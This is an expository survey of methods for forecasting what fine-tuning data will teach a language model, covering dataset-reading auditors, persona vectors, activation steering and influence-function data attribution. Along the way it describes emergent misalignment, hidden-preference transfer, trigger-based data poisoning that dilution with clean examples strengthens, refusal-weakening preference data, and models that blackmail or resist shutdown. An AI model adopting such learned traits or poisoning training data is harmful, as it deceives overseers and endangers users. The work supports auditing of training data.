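The benchmark by Chen and colleagues requires the forecaster to predict whether a side effect will occur at all, which is closer to the task of screening data. Ten of the 32 datasets each demonstrate one fault in one subject, such as financial forecasts that hide their uncertainty. Six are harmless, and the other 16 are ordinary conversations with between 0% and 50% faulty examples mixed in. The faults are subtle enough that an automated safety monitor did not flag them, but a check by GPT-5 found one in every targeted example. The faulty datasets therefore contain something a careful reader could detect, unlike many of Ye and colleagues' datasets.

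Language models still did badly when the researchers simply asked them for a probability. The researchers then built a forecaster that combines four numbers:

- how often this failure mode has emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode
- the dataset's highest such score for any failure mode, as a measure of how broadly it might corrupt a model
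- how often the target model already gives the misaligned answer before training

The second and third numbers come from having models read the data. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples, can search the rest, and writes a report of at most 200 words on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report with some of the examples and scores each failure mode. The researchers average each score over five readings.

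A logistic regression, fitted to 2,336 earlier results, turns the four numbers into a probability:

**probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))**

**s = −1.97 + 0.96 × past frequency − 0.50 × specific push + 2.40 × broadest push − 0.19 × starting rate**

Each input is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, s is −1.97 and the probability is 12%. If both reading scores are one standard deviation above average, s rises to −0.07 and the probability to 48%. If both are one below, the probability falls to 2%. The two reading scores are almost identical (their correlation is 0.97), so leaving out the specific score makes no real difference. The weight on the specific push is negative because the regression uses one score to correct the other, not because the push protects the model.

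The researchers tested the forecaster on nine new datasets and on five models more capable than any it had been fitted to. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model predicts its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Language models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Inkling, an open-weight model, fine-tuned on earlier results | 0.68 |
| Language models shown how weaker models turned out after the same training | 0.72–0.76 |
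| Regression without the two reading scores | 0.74 |
| Regression with all four numbers | 0.80 |

On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, the full forecaster was right 69.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, asked directly, did no better than chance. The forecaster's advantage varied with the choice of test cases, and its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across 200 random splits of the models and datasets.

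Reading the data helped most in predicting which datasets would cause a given failure mode, raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80. It did not help predict which failure modes a given dataset would cause in which models. The AUROC for that task was 0.84 with or without the reading scores, mostly because some failure modes are common and others are rare. The forecaster is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a dataset is hazardous, but it adds little about what form the harm will take.

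In *Training model to predict its own generalization*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Tianyi Qiu attempted a more detailed forecast, predicting the answers a model would give after fine-tuning. Putting training examples in the prompt is a poor substitute for training on them, since emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not when the model only sees the same examples. Qiu therefore fine-tuned copies of a model on bad advice about one subject, such as careers, and recorded their answers about others, such as finance. Qiu then trained the original model to produce those answers when shown a few of the training examples.

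With a model of 4 billion weights, this worked better than prompting alone, even on subjects left out of the forecaster's training. It did no better than simple baselines with a model of half a billion weights. But a person could also guess that training a model on bad career advice leads it to give bad financial advice. Qiu could not reproduce any truly surprising effects in models of up to 14 billion weights, and so could not test the method on them.

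### What reading can and cannot find

Reading works best when the fault is visible in single examples or repeated often enough to show up in a sample. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a way to cover every line of a large dataset, in which language models summarise the data in chunks and another model summarises the summaries. But each summary can drop a faint pattern that matters only because it recurs in thousands of examples. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda likewise distinguish behaviour that is obvious in the documents, where LLM judges can work well, from subtle signals spread across a dataset. Reading more examples does not necessarily help. When Chen and colleagues showed two language models 50, 100, 200 or 350 examples, the models' forecasts were best with 100.

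Better readers may find more of these patterns, but the text alone doesn't determine some effects. If the same dataset changes one model and not another, a forecaster who knows only the dataset must make the same prediction for both and will be wrong about one. For a dataset that affects half of all models, the best possible forecast from the text alone is a 50% chance for each model. The random numbers that Long and Paulo used are an extreme case, since their effect depended even on the random seed of the model's original training. In Chen and colleagues' results, the particular pairing of model and dataset accounted for up to 40% of the variation in whether a failure mode emerged, although this figure includes measurement noise.

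The effect can also depend on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, describe examples in which an unwanted trait always appears with a trigger, such as a particular system prompt. Training on these examples alone had little effect. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the model learned to show the trait whenever the trigger was present. They attribute this to the clean examples ruling out the task itself as the cause of the trait, which leaves the trigger. An auditor cannot see this by reading the two datasets separately, and would find nothing objectionable in the clean one.

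The text of training data doesn't always reveal who wrote it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted behaviours in a version of Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. Negative emotion depended less than the other two on which model had written the training answers. For date confusion and blackmail, having a different model answer small sets of prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not. An auditor can therefore learn more from knowing which model wrote the data than from spending another hour reading it.

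### Recording a prediction before training

An auditor should write down the forecast before training and leave it unchanged, because almost any dataset can seem to explain the result afterwards. The record should include the details any testable forecast needs, such as the starting model and the rubric. It should also name the people or models that wrote the data, describe the other data in the run, and fix the threshold, preferably one based on models fine-tuned on ordinary data.

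The auditor should write an open-ended list of possible effects before looking at any standard list of behaviours, then give a probability for each item on both lists. Averaging several independent readings is more reliable than using one. Ye and colleagues had the GPT-5.6 Luna auditor repeat its multiple-choice test eight times per dataset. The reliability of a single answer was 0.67, where 1 would mean no random variation, and the reliability of the eight-answer average was 0.94.

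Next to each probability, the auditor should note how often ordinary datasets cause the same effect. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Side effect | Frequency in ordinary datasets | Auditor's forecast | Occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 20% | 60% | Yes |
| Resisting shutdown | 70% | 75% | Yes |
| Encouraging drink-driving | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| Inventing sources | 15% | 10% | No |

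The auditor's Brier score is 0.28, compared with 0.41 for someone who copied the second column. Over 90% of that improvement comes from the sycophancy forecast. The correct forecast about shutdown added almost nothing because it was a safe guess, and reading the data did not improve the drink-driving forecast at all. Four forecasts are far too few to judge an auditor, but the same calculation over a hundred datasets would show whether reading the data is worth the effort.

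The developer then has to run every listed test on several models trained with different seeds. If the developer skips the tests for effects that the auditor thought unlikely, the record will contain only the side effects that someone already suspected. Ye and colleagues recommend treating untested behaviours as unknown rather than absent.

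## Predicting from the model's internal response to the data

Unlike reading the text alone, running the data through the model the developer plans to train gives a forecast specific to that model. The activations reflect the concepts the model connects with a text, including some that a human reader would not notice. If a concept is stronger in the activations for the training answers than in those for the model's usual answers, training should strengthen that concept. The forecaster can make this comparison on a sample of the data, without changing any weights.

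### Persona vectors and the projection difference

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this idea in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations along which a trait such as sycophancy varies. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to build one:

1. Write two contrasting instructions, one that asks for the trait (such as evil) and one that asks for its opposite (such as harmlessness).
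2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction. One question for the evil trait asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction.
3. Have an LLM judge score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and keep the answers that pass on both.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each answer at one layer of the model, then over all the answers on each side, and subtract.

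**persona vector = average activation of answers with the trait − average activation of answers without it**

To check the direction, researchers steer the model with the vector, which should bring out the trait.

The forecaster then runs the training answers through the model and measures how far the activations for each one lie along the vector. This distance is the answer's projection. The model also writes its own answer to each training prompt, and the forecaster measures that in the same way:

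**projection difference = average projection of the training answers − average projection of the model's own answers**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only two activations. Sycophantic answers average (5, 2) and the opposite answers average (1, −1). The persona vector is the difference, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.8, 0.6). An answer with activations (4, 3) has a projection of 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0. For a dataset with three prompts:

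| Prompt | Training answer | Projection | Model's own answer | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 5.0 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3.0 | (3, 2) | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 4.0 | (1, 3) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | | 4.0 | | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The projection difference is 1.2, so the data should make the model more sycophantic, even though the second example pulls slightly the other way. Subtracting the projection of the model's own answers matters because 2.8 of the 4.0 is normal for this model on these prompts. Without that step, a dataset made of the model's own answers would also seem to teach sycophancy.

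To convert a projection difference of 1.2 into a forecast in percentage points, the forecaster fits a line to datasets whose effects on the same model are known. If datasets with differences of 0, 0.5 and 2.0 raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 1, 6 and 21 points, the line is 1 + 10 × difference, and the forecast for the new dataset is a 13-point rise. Fitting the line requires training the model on several datasets first, as Sun, Conmy and Engels note in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026). The same projections can also help to choose single examples to delete, but a forecast uses the average across the dataset.

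After training, researchers can compare the forecast with the actual rise in sycophantic answers and with the shift in activations along the same vector. To measure the shift, they subtract the original model's average activation on a set of prompts from the trained model's, then project the difference onto the vector. If the model has become more sycophantic but its activations have hardly moved along the vector, training probably produced the change through a different mechanism.

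*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains why the method could work. Fine-tuning can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. If that vector points along an existing persona vector, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering the model with the persona vector. Blank and colleagues' experiments on number sequences are the clearest example.

### An independent test on values

Sun, Conmy and Engels used projections to predict how training would change a model's ranking of 265 values, such as goal orientation. They measured the rankings with about 44,000 questions that each set two values against each other. They compared each training answer with the model's own answer for ordinary fine-tuning, and the preferred answer with the rejected one for preference training. They also tried gradients and text embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent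 a text's meaning) in place of activations.

Most forecasts were better than chance. Activations worked best for preference training and text embeddings for ordinary fine-tuning. Embeddings failed on a dataset of faulty code, which looks harmless as text but weakened some of the model's safety-related values. Activations predicted this change moderately well. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar forecasts to using all of it, so the method needs little compute when the signal is spread throughout the data.

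Much of this success may come from predicting whether the model will refuse more or fewer requests. In an earlier paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, the same researchers reported a rank correlation of 0.74 between the predicted and actual changes in values during Olmo 3's preference training, and found that most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests. Values linked to refusal rise and fall together, so a method that only detects whether refusals will increase can rank hundreds of values fairly well.

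For one preference dataset, HH-Harmless, the method predicted a safer model because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. The preferred answers were still much less safe than what the model would have written itself. For example, if the rejected answers score 2 for safety, the preferred ones 4 and the model's own 7, the preferred answers are 2 points better than the rejected ones but 3 points worse than the model's own. Forecasters working with preference data should therefore calculate both differences and be cautious when one is positive and the other negative.

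### Adding the data's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a method that needs neither contrasting answers nor earlier training runs. They call the task Data2Behavior. They run the training examples through the model, record the activations at the last token of each, and average them at every layer. Then they add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, such as what its favourite animal is:

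**new activation = activation + α × average activation of the data**

The answers it gives in this state are the forecast. Wang and colleagues tested the method on data that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. People and language models had removed anything visibly related to the preference, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found any sign of it. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each one as its favourite:

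| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise of about 13 points, but the actual rise was 89. It also underestimated the panda preference in a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, predicting 23.2% when the result was 63.4%. A developer who used the method to decide whether an effect was small enough to ignore could make a serious mistake.

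The method predicted that the New York data would raise the preference, but the rate fell after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference also reduced the rate, to 0.8%. The rate with the New York data was 2.6 points higher than that, so the method got the direction of the dataset's own effect right but missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning in general.

The choice of α is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which a forecaster may not be able to identify before training. In a safety test, the sign of α hardly mattered for one dataset of harmless instructions that included safety topics. Adding the data's average raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 47.3%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 48.0%. Data with the opposite average would therefore have led to the same warning. The result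 was more convincing for instructions without safety topics, where adding the average raised the rate to 52.1% and subtracting it had almost no effect. Actual training raised the rate to 44.9%.

The method took between 10% and 27% as much processor time as fine-tuning. This saved between 20 minutes and two hours on a single graphics processor, so a developer could simply train the model on datasets this small. The savings could be larger with more data, because a small sample may be enough. With four of the 8,747 Reagan examples, the forecast was already 15.6%. However, these datasets contained only examples with the hidden preference. The signal in the average would be weaker in a mixture with ordinary data, which Wang and colleagues left for future work.

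### Concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers

The tests on pandas and sycophancy require the forecaster to name the behaviour first. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead search a preference dataset for every concept that training might strengthen or weaken. They did this work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells the method through its platform Silico and so has a financial interest in the results.

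The researchers studied Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on Dolci's example answers but before preference training. They ran both answers in each pair through it and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active. Features that tended to be active together formed a concept, and pairs whose answers involved similar concepts formed a topic. Within each topic, they calculated how much more often each concept appeared in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset.

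Suppose 100 pairs are about medicines. Refusal appears only in the preferred answer in 10 of them and only in the rejected answer in 40, which gives (10 − 40) ÷ 100 = −0.30. If the figure for all other topics is −0.05, subtracting it gives a score of −0.25, so training should make the model refuse questions about medicines less often. Subtracting the figure for other topics is necessary because preferred answers are often longer and so contain more of almost every concept. The researchers kept only results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

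They then ran the preference training and compared the model's answers before and after. The predicted and actual changes had an R-squared of 0.9 for concepts found throughout the dataset and 0.58 for concepts tied to a particular kind of prompt. Many of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them may have had little effect.

The R-squared of 0.9 is impressive, but the prompts for this comparison came from Dolci, so it measures only how well the method predicts in-domain changes, not side effects on unrelated questions. The paper also presents the R-squared as a correlation, so the predicted changes rose and fell with the actual ones but were not necessarily the right size.

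The most important finding was that Dolci weakens refusals. In many pairs, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the research, these requests often used a fictional setting as an excuse. After preference training, models from several families, with up to 70 billion weights, complied with harmful requests more often. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which was an improvement. Sun, Conmy and Engels independently found that Olmo became less safe at this stage.

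The search also found effects that general tests had missed. After training, the model praised users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics, although its overall scores for sycophancy hardly changed. It added more web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all of the links were invented. It also became readier to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Developers are unlikely to think of testing for that, so a method that can find it from the data has an advantage over checking a list of known faults.

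Bhalla and colleagues tested their methods on a known fault by planting references to goblins in 5% of the data at both the fine-tuning and preference stages. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. Four ways of altering the training reduced this, but the researchers had built their goblin direction from separate examples written for the purpose. The experiment therefore shows that they could reduce a fault they already knew about. Goodfire says its search also found the goblins, but does not explain how.

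Repairing the faults was harder than finding them. Changing the training reward to discourage unsafe compliance restored refusals fairly consistently. For four faults tied to particular prompts, including the physics praise and the fan fiction, the best repair reduced the problem on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links, which were still more common than before preference training. Deleting the fan fiction pairs did not fix the fan fiction fault, possibly because the earlier fine-tuning data contained a larger group of similar stories. A developer who inspects only the data for the current stage can miss earlier data that has already shaped the model.

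### Values that strengthen one another

Goodfire argues that its method directly measures what training will teach, whereas a language model reading the dataset has to guess. Liu and colleagues' results support using activations. When they forecast how training on one value affects others, activations did far better than written descriptions of the values. However, the alternatives they tested were text embeddings, not a language model reading the data.

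Researchers trained four base models on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, one value at a time. For 49 of the values, they had enough material for preference training with 4,000 pairs per value. They tested the trained models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

One of their methods builds a persona vector for each value from general examples of following and violating it, then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the vector for honesty is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for humility is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.96, so training on one value should strengthen the other. The forecaster only needs to know which value the training data teaches, so the method is useful when a developer is still deciding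 what to train for, but it cannot detect anything unexpected in the data.

Even the best rank correlation, 0.45, accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the rankings. The similarities were much more stable across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between different models' tables. A developer may therefore be able to use one model's persona vectors for a rough forecast about another.

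Liu and colleagues also tried the method on combinations of values. They trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted text into the trained models' conversations to make it look as if the models had already acted against those values. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions did not predict this reliably. Persona vectors therefore give some indication of how stable a combination will be, but this experiment did not test whether they predict which value a model will follow when two conflict.

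### Concepts without a direction

All these methods assume that the starting model already represents the concept that training will strengthen. This is usually true for common traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions for traits such as evil in Olmo 3 after 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions could still steer the finished assistant. But traits develop at different times, and the direction for humour was barely usable even at the end of pretraining.

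Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked for steering vectors for 53 traits in two models. In Qwen3 8B, all but one of the traits were either already strong or became stronger with steering. In gpt-oss-20b, five traits were neither strong already nor strengthened by steering. The researchers could not test a sixth, evil, in the usual way because the model refused to write the evil answers needed to build the vector. Adding a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model to the original did bring out evil behaviour.

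Failing to build a vector for a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Failure is especially likely for the traits that worry developers most, because safety training teaches models to refuse to demonstrate those traits.

Facts that the model hasn't yet learned are harder to predict from its activations. For example, before Treutlein and colleagues trained their models, the models had no connection between a label such as "City 50337" and the city it stood for, so no existing direction could represent that connection. The activations might show that the data concern geography, but a forecaster would have to combine information from the documents to predict what the model would learn from them.

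### Effects that do not add up

A method that averages over examples also assumes that their effects add up. If one dataset has a projection difference of 1.2 and another has −0.4, an equal mixture of the two has a difference of 0.4. The forecast for a mixture always follows from its parts in this way, so the method cannot represent interactions between those parts.

Forecasting from the average projection could mislead in a case like Clarke and colleagues', where clean examples strengthened a trait tied to a trigger. Clean examples would normally lower the average, so the forecast would fall while the triggered trait grew stronger.

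Steering experiments also show that traits can interfere with each other. Zeng and colleagues added persona vectors to Qwen3 8B two at a time, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs both traits appeared, in others one suppressed the other, and in others both became much weaker. This last outcome occurred only when the model normally showed neither trait. The researchers used both vectors at full strength, so combinations at lower strength might add up more predictably.

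Strengthening one vector does not have a steady effect either. When Wang and colleagues used the average of 32 Reagan examples, the model named Reagan 18.8% of the time with α at 1 and 21.4% with α at 2. With α at 3, the answers began to break down and the rate fell to 3.2%. No strength came close to the 98.4% that training produced. Unlike adding one fixed vector, fine-tuning can adjust many weights to change the model's preference while keeping the model coherent.

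If effects were linear, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset would produce an equal and opposite effect. Sun and colleagues tested this on 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs. The original pairs made the model less safe, while the swapped pairs made it safer and had a larger, more predictable effect. The researchers concluded that strengthening the model's existing tendency towards safety was easier than overcoming it. A forecaster should therefore consider both the model's existing behaviour and the direction in which the data push it.

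### Changes during training

A forecast uses activations and gradients from the model before training, but each update changes them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some evidence that the original values stay useful as training continues. It estimated from the starting weights how training on narrow datasets would change many individual measurements, then trained on each dataset with three random seeds. For insecure code, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual changes after 20 steps, and about the same after 375. A developer choosing data needs to know which dataset will change the measurements, but the paper warns that this result shows only which measurements will change.

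A first reading can also go wrong, as Long and Paulo's estimates from the released model did for random numbers. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that an error too small to notice in the gradient can dominate the result of long training. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and the losses on them are:

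**loss on first weight = ½(w₁ − 1)²**

**loss on second weight = 0.005w₂² − 0.02w₂**

At the start, the slope is −1 for the first weight and −0.02 for the second. If training continues until both slopes are zero, at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the second weight moves twice as far as the first, because its slope is small but takes a long time to disappear. A forecaster who looks only at the starting slopes would expect the second weight to move 2% as far as the first, and might dismiss its slope as noise from a small sample of data. The 2% forecast is nearly right if training stops early.

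The result also depends on training choices other than the data, such as the optimiser. When plain gradient descent failed to pass on preferences through number sequences, Blank and colleagues traced the failure to a few adapter weights with very large gradients, which drowned out a small but consistent push towards the teacher's vector. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise reports that different preference-training methods can produce different values from the same preference data. A line fitted to the projection differences and results of earlier training runs is therefore reliable only for new runs with the same training method.

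## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Data attribution starts from something a trained model does, such as giving a wrong answer about a medicine, and works back to estimate how much each training example contributed. Researchers usually measure a contribution by predicting how the answer would change if the developer retrained the model without that example. Accurate attribution would therefore help an auditor explain a model's behaviour and help a developer decide which data to change before the next training run.

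Retraining a model without one example would show how that example affects its behaviour, but testing every example in a dataset of a million this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate these effects from the trained model, without retraining. Frank Hampel described them for statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

### The influence function

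Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the derivation, which has four steps:

1. Training on n examples finds the weights with the lowest average loss. At that point the gradients of the examples cancel out, so the average gradient is zero.
2. Suppose one example now counts slightly more, because ε times its loss is added to the average. The gradients no longer cancel, and the lowest point moves.
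3. The weights move until the curve of the loss produces an equal and opposite gradient. For a small ε, the change in the weights is −ε × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example). H is the Hessian, a table that records how quickly the slope for each weight changes as each weight moves.
4. Leaving the example out corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the loss on a query, the output to be explained, gives the change in that loss.

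The result is:

**rise in query loss without the example ≈ (1/n) × query gradient · H⁻¹ · example gradient**

The example gradient measures how strongly the example was pushing on each weight. The inverse Hessian converts the removal of that push into a change in the weights, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The query gradient measures how much that change affects the model's prediction of the query. A positive result means the model would predict the query less well without the example, so the example supported that output.

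Suppose the toy model, whose one weight *w* sets how confident its answers sound, is trained on 300 textbook passages with a confidence of 8 and 100 forum posts with a confidence of 2, so *w* settles at 6.5. The query is a legal answer with a confidence of 4. The loss on an example is half the squared difference between *w* and the example's confidence, so the Hessian is 1. The gradient of a forum post is 6.5 − 2 = 4.5, and the gradient of the query is 6.5 − 4 = 2.5. The formula predicts that leaving out one forum post will raise the loss on the query by 2.5 × 4.5 ÷ 400 = 0.0281. Retraining without the post moves *w* to 6.511 and raises the loss by 0.0283.

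### Assumptions that neural networks break

The formula works well in the toy model because the toy model meets all its assumptions. Neural networks usually break them:

- **Training has reached the lowest point.** Developers usually stop earlier, so the gradients do not cancel.
- **The loss curves upwards in every direction.** In a neural network, many changes to the weights leave the loss as it was. The curvature in those directions is zero, and the formula would have to divide by it.
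- **Only the final weights matter.** The formula ignores the order of the examples and the random seed, both of which affect the trained model.
- **The change is small.** The formula extends a straight line from the current dataset, so it becomes less accurate as more data are left out.

The usual fix for the second problem is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature. If the curvature is 0.001, a push of 1 moves a weight by 1,000, but damping of 0.1 reduces this to about 10. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that such fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer corresponds to retraining without the example.

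Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a reason why influence functions can still be useful. Another way to calculate an example's effect on the final weights is to differentiate through every step of training, a method called unrolled differentiation. They proved that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate this calculation when training is long enough, even if the loss has many low points.

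### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 100 million weights has 10¹⁶ entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods that avoid this problem. All three compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, using random combinations of its entries that roughly preserve the similarities between gradients. They also scale the gradients to the same length, so that a few examples with very large gradients do not dominate the results.

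Gradient similarity, or GradSim, scores an example highly if training on it would move the weights in a similar direction to training on the query. It doesn't use curvature, and it takes by far the least compute of the three methods.

TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients. It gives less weight to directions that many gradients share, much as a search engine gives less weight to common words.

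K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time, using one small table for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two tables have two million in total. A variant, EK-FAC, makes another pass over the data to correct the result.

### Learning from retraining

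Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid the Hessian by using real training runs. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record the same output from each. They then fit a linear formula:

**predicted output = constant + sum of the coefficients of the examples in the subset**

The coefficient of an example is its average effect across the subsets. If models trained with a certain passage flatter users 3 percentage points more often, other things being equal, the passage has a coefficient of 3. The fit requires no assumptions about how training works, and it shows how well a linear formula can predict behaviour. But it needs many training runs, which makes it impractical for large language models.

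Retraining is also how researchers check the other methods. *MAGIC* describes the standard test, the linear datamodelling score:

1. Choose random subsets of the training data, each missing the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. Predict each loss from the attribution scores.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, and average it over many queries.

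A score of 1 means that the method ranks all the retrained models correctly, even if its predictions are the wrong size. The test also uses random subsets, whereas an auditor will usually want to remove the examples that the method scores highest. Similar examples tend to get high scores together, so a method could do well on random subsets and worse when the highest-scoring examples are removed.

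### Following the training run

*MAGIC* calculates the effect of each example over the whole training run. It fixes the random seed and the order of the data, then works backwards from the final model. At each update, it calculates how the result would have changed if an example in the batch had counted slightly more or less, including the effects on all later updates.

For a 2-billion-weight Gemma model fine-tuned on instructions, this method scored 0.97 when 1% of the data was missing, while TRAK (another gradient method) and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, *MAGIC* reports a score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. Its predictions were also about the right size, unlike those of the older methods. Accuracy fell as the share of missing data grew towards 20%.

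These scores apply to repeating one particular run with some of its data removed. A developer who retrains with a new seed also gets random variation that no attribution method can predict. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so 100 queries could take as much as several hundred training runs. The training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard training recipes do not meet this condition. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting model, but the method then cannot attribute any behaviour to the data used in those steps.

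Methods that use less compute approximate the same calculation. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated where the errors in these approximations come from. They left one example out of a single update, replayed the rest of the training run and compared the resulting change in loss with the estimated change.

The largest avoidable error in existing methods came from assuming plain gradient descent. Developers almost always train language models with AdamW, which carries over part of earlier gradients and rescales the update for each weight. The researchers derived a version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence. It raised the rank correlation between predictions and the results of actual retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, trained with a peak step size of 0.00001, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with a billion weights, at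 the smallest step size they tried.

Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. This error grows with step size and accumulates over later updates. When the Llama model's step size was 12 times larger, even the corrected method reached a correlation of only 0.28. For an image classifier trained with steps of 0.001, the correlation was 0.09. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so an auditor could use them to identify which scores not to trust.

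Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, who include some of the same researchers, compared several methods on larger models. They continued training each model on 512 short passages from Wikipedia, repeated the run 50 times with a different passage missing, and measured the loss on 64 other passages. The table shows the average rank correlation between the attribution scores and the actual changes. A dash means that the method needed more memory than was available:

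| Method | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.85 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, sample of weights | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Following the training run clearly helps, and using only a sample of the weights keeps much of the benefit. On the Olmo model, the sampled version took under three minutes for all 64 queries, compared with almost an hour for EK-FAC. But each of these runs had only 16 updates and a small step size, and such methods make the smallest errors under those conditions. Pretraining takes far more updates, so these correlations are weak evidence of how well the methods would trace a behaviour back to pretraining data.

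### A test with known causes

Correlations with retraining measure how accurate the scores are, but not whether the top-ranked examples are related to the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by creating behaviours with a known source. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property. If only the first model learned the behaviour, the removed sentences should be its source, and a good attribution method should find them.

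The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested four grammatical properties, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, with pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were correct, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For these, they removed sentences that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one of them unless that name was too common in the corpus.

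For the larger models, removing the sentences lowered accuracy to chance or below on every grammatical property except the easiest, sentences such as "There are few cars". The researchers then ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for models trained on about 5 billion tokens. The comparison is with BM25, a standard keyword search:

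| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" | At most 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | At most 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

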